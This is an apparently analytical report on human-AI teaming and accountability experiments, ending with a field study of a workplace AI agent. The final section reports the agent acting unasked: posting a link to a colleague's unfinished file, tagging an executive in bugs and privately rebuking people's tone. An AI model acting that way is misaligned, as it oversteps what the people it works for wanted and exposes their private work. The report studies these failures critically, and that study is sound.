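Few of the papers were about accountability. Of the 50 that studied either a person paired with an AI or a team of human peers, seven described their outcomes with terms such as accountability or oversight.

The 86 papers are not a representative sample, so the proportions may differ across the field. Classifying them also required a lot of judgement. Before disagreements were settled, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in 9 of 16 papers and another pair in 7 of 15. This makes the exact figure of 36 less certain, but it also supports Shi and colleagues' complaint, since trained readers with the full text often disagreed about what kind of team a paper described.

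### Who decides and who acts

Older experiments did vary the division of work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert report written mainly for the military, reviews studies in which a machine took over different parts of a simulated task. In some, the machine gathered information, in others it also recommended a decision, and in others it carried the decision out.

The results depended strongly on which part of the task was automated. Automation that helped people understand a situation was the most useful and the least likely to leave them unprepared when it failed. People were most likely to be unprepared when automation handled an entire function, from collecting data to acting on it. With more automation, people performed better while it worked, but they relied on it more and coped worse when it failed. Keeping them partly involved made them more aware of what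 was happening, though generally not enough to solve these problems.

Most of this research used automation much simpler than today's agents, but it supports having the invoice agent fetch the delivery note and leaving the comparison to the manager.

The report also compares letting the system adjust how much is automated during a task with letting the person do it. The few studies that compared the two generally favoured leaving it to the person, on workload, performance and preference. However, people may be too busy to make the change when they most need it. For example, a manager with 400 drafts in the queue is unlikely to stop and adjust the agent's settings. Periods of manual work helped people keep their skills.

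Other experiments gave people the final decision and varied the quality of the AI's advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes two of them. In the first, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. These specialists were looking at the evidence themselves, so a manager who sees only a summary would probably do no better at catching bad advice.

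In the second, recruiters with a better AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Aghion and Tirole's model of authority predicts the less careful checking but not the worse performance. In the model, a manager who checks less because the agent has improved still ends up better off. The recruiters evidently reduced their checking more than their AI's quality justified, so a company can't assume that managers will check the right amount on their own.

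### Whether people and AI do better together

The largest body of experiments compares people working with AI, people working alone and, less often, AI working alone. Meta-analyses combine such results with a standardised measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

Hedges' g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the combination scored 5 points higher.

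Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combination beat both when the person was the stronger (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss, so at the time it seemed possible that the problem was disappearing.

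It has not disappeared. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the researchers' earlier meta-analysis.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
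| Results combined | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 is the least reliable, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20, which is still a loss. The experiments also varied greatly, so an average is a poor guide to any particular job. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

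The most useful finding for dividing roles is that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This held whether the combination was compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. It favours having the agent collect the documents and the manager investigate the discrepancies, over having both judge the same invoice. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments. They tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

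As AI improves, it matters more when a human-AI team performs worse than the better of the two would alone. If an agent already compares documents more accurately than the manager does, the manager's review may make the results worse by overruling correct drafts and missing wrong ones. A company might still want a person to approve payments so that someone can explain them, or because the agent's rare errors are expensive. An accuracy score doesn't measure whether someone can explain a payment, and it reflects the expense of rare errors only if the experiment weights errors by their cost.

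The National Academies committee thought that people should be in charge of human-AI teams, for both ethical and practical reasons, but it did not expect this to improve results automatically. It judged that a team will outperform people or AI alone only if the people can predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time.

### Working with an AI partner

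Most of the experiments in these reviews treat AI as an adviser. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave it almost the same powers as a human colleague. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people in the US to work with another person or with an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to produce advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-4o and could chat, write and edit text, choose pictures and generate new ones with Dall-E 3, but it could not submit an ad. Participants were not told until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 94.5% of those working with the agent guessed correctly.

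People with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner, although two people made about a third more ads in total than one person with an AI partner. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text of the ads made with AI 0.32 points higher than that of the ads made by two people, but the images 0.14 points lower. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where the two kinds performed about equally well.

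Participants decided for themselves how to divide the work, so their behaviour shows which roles people adopt without instruction. Compared with people in human pairs, those with an AI agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits. They left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. They became supervisors within minutes, without a job description or training in supervision. Those who delegated more got better text but submitted fewer ads. This last result is only a correlation, and Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged.

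Some of the 50% gain could come from needing one approval instead of two. In human pairs, both members had to confirm each ad before it was submitted, whereas a person working with the agent needed nobody's agreement. Ju and Aral also acknowledge that they had no group of people working alone, so they can't say how much the agent contributed. A company that replaced one of two approvers with an agent would probably see a similar rise in output, regardless of the agent's quality.

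The other large experiment took place inside the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned professionals there, 791 according to the published version, to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. The model was GPT-4, according to a summary of the same name by the consultancy The Change Lab. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a working day on real problems from their own business units, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders.

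Individuals working with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs working without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups wrote more balanced proposals. AI mainly improved the ideas people generated. It helped less with choosing among them, where human judgement remained useful.

These results suggest that AI can supply some of the knowledge a colleague from another department would bring, but it cannot supply that department's agreement. A commercial manager who writes a technically sound proposal with AI still has to persuade the researchers to build the product, and they may object to something that neither the manager nor the AI thought of. The experiment measured the quality of proposals at the end of the day, before they reached this stage.

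Neither experiment varied how clearly people understood their roles. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, argue that a team with AI needs well-defined roles to give it structure and the freedom to change them so that it can adapt. That freedom worked for the coal miners, but they could all do each other's jobs. An experiment could test whether it also works with AI by telling some pairs exactly who checks what, letting others work it out, and then introducing an error that neither group had planned for.

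### What a single session leaves out

Neither Ju and Aral's experiment nor the one at Procter & Gamble involved sanctions. Ju and Aral paid their participants $9 each and awarded two prizes of $100. Someone who takes part for 40 minutes has no role to lose, so the worst that could happen to a careless participant was to miss a prize. The professionals at Procter & Gamble had more at stake, but this was mostly a chance to impress senior managers.

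It is hard to know which way this biases the results. The threat of a reprimand might make people check the AI's work more carefully than they do in a laboratory, or it might lead them to accept every recommendation because following the system is easier to defend than overruling it. Over several months, a manager might learn which of an agent's drafts to distrust, or might stop reading them after the first hundred turned out to be correct. AutoAnalysis can't settle this because its estimates don't cover longer-term effects on learning, skills or the performance of organisations.

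Participants in an experiment keep the skills they arrived with, so a single session is too short for researchers to observe the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, or what happens to careers when a company stops hiring clerks. In a company, the people who configure the agent, receive the goods and sign the payments usually work in different departments, with different bosses and targets. The pairs at Procter & Gamble came from different departments, but they worked together for only a day, on a shared task that gave them little reason to shift blame onto each other.

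Some of these limits come from cost and convenience, and a large employer could avoid them by running the experiment in its own offices. It could randomly choose which offices let warehouse staff hold a payment, then compare wrong payments between the two groups of offices after six months.

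## Experiments on who is held accountable for AI work

Two sets of experiments from 2026 asked people to divide responsibility for work that involved an AI system, and their results seem to conflict. In one, some managers took less responsibility for documents when they believed that an "AI employee" had drafted them. In the other, people assigned more responsibility to workers paired with an AI than to workers paired with another person. A company would write different rules for the manager with the invoices depending on whether it expected AI to reduce or increase that manager's responsibility.

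### AI agents on the chart

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Emma Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work at BCG's research arm. Of the managers, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisational chart or on a "work chart", which can include people and AI.

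Their example of an AI employee, an imaginary agent called "Heath Ledger", closely resembles the invoice case. The agent has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and can schedule a payment, but only a human manager can release the money.

The 23% is a rough guide to how common the practice is, because a research firm recruited the managers from its network of professionals rather than at random. Managers who reported agents on a chart were more likely to work for companies with more than 10,000 staff (31%, compared with 17% of the other managers). Surprisingly, they were also twice as likely to say that their organisation discourages people from using AI (18%). Inconsistent policies at large companies might explain this, but some managers may have misunderstood a question. The main result of the experiment depends on the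 question about charts.

### The same documents with different authors

About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five documents with planted errors. HR managers received job descriptions, finance managers received budgets, and everyone had 20 minutes to check as many as they could. The researchers randomly varied who they said had written the documents. One group read that they themselves had used an AI tool to write the drafts, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee. In the last two groups, the employee was said to have joined the manager's team six months earlier and to appear on the department's chart.

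Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part in the experiment and 813 passed an attention check. Across all 813, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared only among managers who had said in the survey that their own company lists AI agents on a chart.

The researchers scored each manager's review with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and recall is the share of the planted errors the manager flagged.

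F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Among managers with agents on the chart, average F1 was 0.44 for those who believed a tool had written the drafts and 0.07 lower, or about 16%, for those who believed ALEX-3 had. Wiles and colleagues describe this as a 16% reduction in error catching, but F1 also falls when a manager flags things that are not errors. Recall alone fell from 37% to about 30%, a somewhat larger drop of about 19%. These managers missed most of the planted errors under either label.

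The researchers also asked the managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly all said yes when asking for a review carried no penalty. In a second version of the question, managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Among managers with agents on the chart, 50% of the tool group asked for a review under these rules, and the share in the AI employee group was 22 percentage points higher.

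Wiles sees this as a way of passing on responsibility. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The experiment also supports a kinder interpretation. The rules rewarded managers who had done badly for requesting another review, and the extra requests came largely from those managers. In this subgroup, the employee label made requests match the need for them more closely. The managers may have known that they had not checked properly, which is better than signing with misplaced confidence. Whether the extra requests help a company depends on the next reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. A second manager who assumed that the first had read the budget would sign it without finding any errors.

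Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among several parties. The table gives approximate averages after statistical adjustment. Rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding and an "other" option.

| Managers and supposed author | Manager | Team | AI system | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All managers, AI tool | 59 | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| All managers, AI employee | 58 | 19 | 17 | 5 |
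| All managers, human employee | 56 | 33 | 0 | 8 |
| Agents on the chart, AI tool | 51 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| Agents on the chart, AI employee | 42 | 24 | 27 | 5 |

In the last group, managers assigned 9 fewer points of accountability to themselves and 8 more to the AI than managers in the same kind of company who believed they had used a tool. They still held themselves more accountable than they held anyone else.

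Wiles and colleagues think the label changes how managers see their task. People expect to check a spreadsheet themselves because its mistakes are their own, whereas mistakes in a subordinate's draft seem to belong to the subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager keeps formal authority over the document while real authority moves towards its supposed author. With a human author, some of the accountability can move too, because the company can discipline or retrain Alex. It can't do the same to ALEX-3, so nobody will be accountable for the 27 points that managers assigned to the AI.

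One manager they interviewed partly recognised the problem, saying that the company would not give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, but that an error was still "on the technology". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that people at another manager's company ask why an agent called Kevin made a mistake. If Kevin had approved the payment for 400 chairs, it would be better to ask who let it work without a delivery note.

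### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Wiles and colleagues don't report how many managers were in the subgroup. If the 23% from the survey also applied to the 813 managers who completed the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each supposed author. The error scores cover only 713 of the 813, which would reduce this to about 55 for each supposed author.

Groups this small give imprecise estimates. The employee label lowered F1 by 0.084 more among managers with agents on the chart than among the others, with a standard error of 0.039. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to −0.01, so the true difference could be twice as large or close to zero. The evidence is stronger for requests for review and weaker for accountability, where the differences between the two kinds of company are significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%.

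It also matters whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup. Researchers who examine enough subgroups will find an effect in one by chance, and a public registration written beforehand helps readers judge how likely that is. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment on 6 January, three days before it began. (The March draft of the paper dates the experiment to January 2025, apparently by mistake.) The public entry says the researchers balanced the groups by the manager's field, how often they review work and how often they use AI. It does not mention organisational charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil, in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a practitioner's commentary from late November on a newer version of the paper, reports that this subgroup analysis was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

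Accountability is also missing from the public list of outcomes, although it might come under "preferences over firm governance". None of this means the researchers went looking for a result. They asked about charts before the experiment and had a reason to expect a difference, since "AI employee" may sound like a gimmick to someone whose company has none. They also checked whether daily use of AI, working in the technology industry or working for a large firm produced the same pattern, and none did. The finding is a good reason to run a second experiment, but a company should not treat the 16% as settled.

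Even if the subgroup result is real, it does not prove that adding an agent to a chart makes managers less careful. The researchers randomly assigned the label, so they can attribute a difference within the subgroup to it, but they did not randomly assign managers to companies. Managers whose companies had agents on the chart were more likely to be below director level, for example, and this or another difference in the managers or their employers could explain why the label affected them.

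The descriptions given to the two groups also differed in more than the label. The tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while the other managers read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool's work more carefully than that of an assistant that has been in use for six months, whatever it is called. The wording also presented managers in the tool group as having written the drafts themselves, and the other managers as supervising the writer. That difference is central to the theory, but a company could change it without giving the software a name, for example by telling managers that the agent's drafts count as their own work.

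The main pattern did not change when the paper was revised. The March draft is marked as preliminary, and HCAMag reports the same 16% from a version published in July with the subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. Heil reports 17% from the newer version, with the same figures for review requests and accountability. According to Heil, that version calls the pattern a "hot potato" effect and suggests that asking for another review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone. This motive is plausible in a company with auditors, but the experiment had none, so it could explain the managers' behaviour there only as a habit carried over from work.

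### From a subgroup to managers in general

Many readers will know this experiment from summaries that omit the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which describes a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the research team, reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. It says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, and presents both this result and the shifts of 9 and 8 points in accountability as if they applied to everyone. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also omit the subgroup in a summary for the BCG Henderson Institute. They add that the experiment found a loss of professional identity and trust, but the March draft reports these as correlations from the survey.

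The newsletter Confluence (2026) repeated the general claim and advised leaders to "leave the org charts alone". SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) opens with the claim that managers review work less carefully and only later explains that the differences across the full sample were small. The abstract for Wiles's April talk, MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), correctly limits the results to companies that already list AI agents on their org charts.

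Because of this omission, the summaries could lead a company that is about to name its first agent to expect its managers to miss more errors as soon as it introduces the name. The experiment gives no reason to expect that. For managers without agents on a chart, the estimated effect of the label on F1 was a rise of 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect might still develop once the name is an established part of how people work.

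SUCCESS also draws a doubtful lesson from the requests for review. The magazine recommends making second reviews free, because requests fell from 98% when they were free to 45% when managers could lose tickets by asking. But only managers who had caught more than half of the errors lost tickets this way, and the others gained them. Many of the managers who declined would have gained tickets by asking, so they probably overestimated how well they had done. If reviews are free and nearly everyone asks for one, the second reviewer can no longer use the requests to identify which documents need attention, and the company has doubled the queue.

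### Sharing the blame with an AI partner

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, started from the worry that workers might blame an AI partner whenever possible, since earlier research had found that people readily blame algorithms and protect themselves. They ran four studies with 1,801 English-speaking members of an online panel.

Each participant read about a team that processed loan applications at a bank, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system. An internal investigation then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The description did not indicate which partner had caused it. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, with 100 assigning all of it to a particular human worker. This worker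 was the participant in some versions and somebody else in others.

| Study | Whose responsibility | AI partner | Human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another worker's | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Another worker's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
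| 4 (601 people) | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | Another worker's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

The difference was in the same direction every time. It was about as large when the mistake was a misnumbered file that made colleagues work overtime as when the team had falsified customers' finances. (Nyilasy and colleagues' overview gives a difference of 14.2 points for serious harm in Study 2, but 13.2 is consistent with the rest of their analysis.) In Study 4, participants judged themselves less harshly than they judged a stranger called Jo, but having an AI partner raised both scores.

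Participants judged themselves in a less self-sacrificing way than the name of the effect suggests. With a human partner, they took less than half of the responsibility in all three studies that measured this. With an AI partner, they took slightly less than half in Study 1 and between 55 and 59 points in the other two. Part of the effect may be that people stopped favouring themselves when they had no human colleague to share the blame with.

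The averages also don't show that people broadly agreed two human colleagues should share responsibility about equally, but agreed much less about a person and an AI. In Study 1, scores had a standard deviation of 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one. In the serious-harm version of Study 2, the figures were 23 and 11. When an employee has to explain a mistake like the 400 chairs, the verdict may therefore depend heavily on who is judging.

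### Why people look to the human

Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, or how free someone seems to act independently. People blame a mechanic who followed orders less than the executive who gave them. An AI system works within instructions and restrictions that others set, so people see it as having little choice and shift responsibility to the partner who could have questioned or overruled it.

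To test this, the researchers also asked participants in Study 2 to divide autonomy between the two partners. Participants gave the human worker considerably more autonomy when the partner was an AI. Having an AI partner raised the human's responsibility by 12.2 points overall, and by 6.8 points when the researchers controlled for perceived autonomy. Autonomy therefore statistically accounts for about 5.3 points, a little under half of the effect.

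This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Participants rated the AI's autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their earlier answer. A stronger test would vary the AI's autonomy directly, for instance by telling some participants that it could approve loans by itself and others that it could only make recommendations.

The researchers found evidence against two alternative explanations. One was that AI threatens people's sense of worth, and that they compensate by taking ownership of mistakes. In Study 3, an AI partner did not significantly increase feelings of threat, and people who felt threatened took less responsibility. The other was that people judge the AI by its mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong. Participants in Study 4 attributed less mental ability to the AI than to a human colleague, but this did not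 predict how they divided responsibility.

The research has limits, several of which Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge. The studies involved no real loans or job losses, and all were set in a bank. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, although they have published their data and code. Chance is unlikely to explain the same result in four studies, but the studies are too similar to show whether the effect extends to other settings, such as hospitals or invoice processing.

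The slider itself may produce some of the effect. It let participants assign responsibility only to the human or the AI, so those who thought it made no sense to blame software had to assign the points to the human. Many might have preferred to blame whoever bought the system or decided that one person and an AI should handle all the loans. Because the questionnaire left those people out, it could not capture Thompson's problem of many hands.

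Nyilasy and colleagues also argue that participants had no good reason to favour either partner, so an even split would have been the right answer. That is true if "responsible" means having caused the mistake. If it means having a duty to explain the mistake, only the human qualifies, and the human's 65 points are too few. The slider did not specify which meaning was intended. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could prevent responsibility gaps, but could also place unfair blame on the employee who worked beside the AI, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

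### How both results can hold

The two papers answer different questions, and most of the apparent conflict comes from summarising both as findings about whether people blame AI.

| | Wiles and colleagues | Nyilasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | An AI called a tool or an employee | An AI partner or a human partner |
| Participants | HR and finance managers | Members of an online panel |
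| Task | Review documents with planted errors | Read about an imagined mistake |
| The human's position | Supervisor who signs off | Partner who shares the work |
| When people assigned responsibility | After the review, with no known failure | After an investigation had blamed the team |
| Who could receive it | Manager, team, AI, leadership, others | The two partners |

Wiles and colleagues' data allow one comparison close to Nyilasy's, between managers who supervised the AI employee, ALEX-3, and those who supervised the human Alex. Across all managers, those with the AI employee kept about 2 points more accountability for themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction, but this one is too small to distinguish from no difference. Among managers without agents on the chart, the gap was about 4 points in the same direction. Among those with agents on the chart,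 it reversed, and managers of the AI employee kept about 6 points less by one estimation method and about 15 points less by another.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggested that their effect might reverse if people saw the AI as having broad delegated authority. A place on the organisational chart could well give that impression. Both papers' results would then fit the hypothesis that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to decide. An unnamed "Artificial Intelligence system" seems to have little freedom, so responsibility goes to its human partner. ALEX-3 may seem to have more, at least to managers used to seeing agents listed beside their colleagues. Wiles and colleagues did not measure perceived autonomy, so this is a guess, but an experiment could easily test it.

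Timing may matter just as much. Their managers assigned accountability while the documents were still drafts and had caused no harm, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues' participants assigned it after an investigation. In the invoice case, the same manager would face both situations. When the draft arrives, the manager thinks of it as the agent's work and reads it quickly. Some weeks later, the finance director asks about the chairs, and everyone in the room, perhaps including the manager, holds the person who signed responsible. The manager would therefore feel most responsible only after it was too late for checking to help.

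No experiment has followed the same people through both moments, so this sequence combines findings from different populations and tasks. Both papers also measure opinions about accountability. Nobody in either experiment had to answer to a forum in Bovens's sense, and a director who privately assigns 27 points to the software must still decide which person to ask for an explanation.

### Whether having to answer makes people check

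If people check work less carefully when they feel less accountable, making them more accountable should improve their checking. Wiles and colleagues support this with a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which concluded that people examine information more carefully when they expect others to evaluate their judgement.

In the classic experiment with automation, published in 2000 as *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied two kinds of error that people make with an automated aid in simulated flight tasks. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out. In errors of commission, they follow the aid's advice even though more reliable information contradicts it. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than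 the others.

The result suggests that a company should be specific about what its managers are accountable for. A manager who must justify the accuracy of approvals has a reason to open the delivery note, which a manager accountable for clearing the queue by five o'clock has a reason to skip. But the aid in the experiment was far simpler than an AI agent that writes persuasive explanations. Participants could also consult the information that would have exposed its mistakes, which a manager without access to the warehouse records couldn't do, even under pressure to be accurate.

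Accountability may also become more expensive as AI improves. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the rarer an AI system's errors are, the more it can cost to motivate people to stay vigilant. For example, suppose that checking an invoice takes $3 worth of an approver's effort and always catches any error, and that every missed error eventually comes to light. If the AI agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, preventing one error takes an average of $300 worth of checking. An approver who weighs only personal costs will check only if a missed error would cost them more than that, whether through a lost bonus or a reprimand. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the penalty must exceed $3,000.

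Few companies could fairly impose such a penalty on a manager for missing one invoice in a thousand. Planting errors reduces the penalty needed. If the company adds errors to 2% of the drafts and tells the approver that it does so, about 2.1% of the drafts contain an error, and a penalty or forgone reward of about $140 is enough. The company would have to treat missing a planted error as seriously as missing a real one, and provide time for the checks.

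*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a formal model to examine when rational workers judged on outcomes verify AI output less. In such models, careless checking is a response to incentives. Wiles and colleagues' results suggest that incentives do not fully explain it, because their managers faced the same rules regardless of who was said to have written the documents. If the label did change how well some of them checked, a company could set the right incentives and still lose part of the benefit because of how it describes its agents.

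### A study that could settle the conflict

A convincing experiment would take place in a company that uses an AI agent for routine drafts but has not yet put it on the organisation chart. The company could decide at random which departments present the agent as a tool and which give it a name, a title and a place on the chart. This would remove the main weakness of Wiles and colleagues' subgroup, where the companies made that choice themselves. All departments would have used the agent for the same length of time and would receive drafts of the same quality. After three months, when the name was no longer a novelty, the researchers would start planting errors in the drafts.

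Some drafts would come from human colleagues and contain similar planted errors, to allow the comparison that Nyilasy and colleagues made. Within each department, the researchers would also randomly assign some approvers to explain a sample of their decisions to an internal auditor every month. That would show whether accountability pressure improves checking, and whether it still does when the AI has a job title.

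The researchers would have to track each error from the first review to the final explanation. System records could show whether the approver opened the delivery note and how long they spent on the draft. If the approver asked for a second review, the researchers would record whether the second reviewer found the error, which is missing from the ALEX-3 experiment. When an error got through, the approver, the auditor and the finance director would each divide responsibility among the same list of parties, including the agent's administrator, its supplier and whoever set the number of drafts. The researchers would stop the payments, tell everyone afterwards which errors were planted, and make sure that nobody was penalised for them.

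The study would need about 140 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.07 in F1, if scores varied as much as in Wiles and colleagues' full sample. Their subgroup had only about 55 reviewers in each group. Assigning whole departments to groups would raise the number needed further, because colleagues influence each other. The researchers should publish their analysis plan first and name the comparison between charted and uncharted agents as the main one.

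Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), in *Creating AI Coworkers*, registered an experiment in July at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. A random half of the employees receive credit for the agents they create, through recognition, visibility and opportunities for promotion. A company willing to randomise credit could also randomise who must answer for the agents' mistakes.

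If approvers checked less carefully in departments with a named agent, and the auditor and director still held them mainly responsible, both papers would be right. If the name made no difference after three months, the subgroup result was probably due to chance or to the kind of company that puts agents on organisation charts. If the director blamed the agent as readily as the approvers did, the effect Nyilasy and colleagues found would not extend to a workplace where the AI has a title.

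## Observation of AI agents in working organisations

No one has yet run such an experiment, so the best evidence on working with an AI agent for months comes from interviews with and observation of people doing it. The most detailed account is *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes its setting only as a large technology company, but its authors all work at Google or Google DeepMind and include the people who built the agent.

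### An agent with a colleague's access

The agent, called Team Agent in the paper, had its own account. A team could give it the same access to chats, documents and code as a human colleague. People could tag it when they wanted its help, but it also acted unasked. It might file a bug report when a chat mentioned a software fault, or schedule a meeting when a discussion seemed to need one. It summarised threads, searched company records and sent people private messages, including some about the recipient's tone. Its developers instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate.

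The company put the agent into more than 20 teams, where it produced over 11,000 responses in five months. The formal rules for its use were careful. Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined, and an administrator in each team chose which folders it could read by default. The agent could start private conversations only with people on an approved list, and anyone could tag a message or document to hide it from the agent.

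In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams for about 45 minutes each. The interviewers had no part in designing the agent, joined the project after its release and kept the raw interviews from the developers. They worked for the same company as the developers, who reviewed the finished paper, but the findings are critical enough that this probably did little to soften them. Eleven of the 17 participants were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less.

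### Rules that nobody had written down

Most agent failures at Google were small and happened because the agent didn't know how a particular team worked. Agent failures that reach the press tend to be more serious, such as a deleted database.

The agent treated the final plans, old drafts and half-formed ideas in a shared folder as equally current, although the people who used the folder knew which was which. One participant said it quoted outdated notes as if they were "the law of the land". It also added comments wherever two versions of a document conflicted, so one team's developers arrived in the morning to many notifications about errors that didn't exist. An invoice agent could make the same mistake by using the original version of a purchase order that someone had since amended.

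The agent also misjudged rank and privacy. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, although executives don't fix bugs. When a participant told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished file. The agent had permission to open the file, and the participant's colleagues may have had it too, but most of them would have known not to share it. Companies use permissions to control who can open files and rely on employees' tact in sharing them, so the usual rules did not fit an agent that lacked this tact.

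Better rules were hard to write. To protect confidences, the developers prevented the agent from using private conversations when it spoke in a group. But a good programme manager often acts on what people say privately without repeating it, and the agent could no longer do that. One participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes misjudge what they can share widely.

In discussions, the agent took sarcasm literally and mistook lively debate for conflict. It would interrupt to suggest that two people hold a meeting neither wanted, which they then had to turn down.

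The agent's initiative was also useful. It found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried, and it persuaded another participant to correct work that had drifted from the team's plan. In a channel with 1,500 members, it nudged two people who were monopolising the conversation to move to a side thread. Allowing it to act only when asked would have prevented most of the disruption, but also some of its most valuable work.

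### Tool, intern or teammate

Participants disagreed about what the agent was. One insisted that "my teammates are humans" and compared the agent to ordinary coding software. A second team gave it a name and female pronouns, and one member described it as having a soul. In a third team, an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, and it replied privately that it would appreciate getting such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and shared the message, and a colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." Others called the agent a talkative intern, a failing apprentice or a puppy.

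These differences mattered most when the agent commented on people's behaviour. One participant thought its private messages about tone encouraged good manners, while another was alarmed that it had rebuked a colleague for a joke. A third believed that only managers should give such feedback. One manager, however, could imagine the agent usefully pointing out bad behaviour that nobody on the team dared to mention. The agent had no agreed rank, and in most companies rank helps to settle who may correct whom.

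Qadri and colleagues conclude that neither "tool" nor "teammate" fits the agent. A tool does nothing until someone uses it, whereas this agent assigned people to tasks and told them how to behave. Unlike a human teammate, it has no reputation to care about. The researchers propose treating agents as a new kind of "non-human organisational actor". This describes the problem well, but a team still has to decide who may instruct the agent and when it may interrupt. Alter's method of choosing a separate role for each activity is more practical. For example, a team could let the agent file bug reports but suggest meetings only when someone asks.

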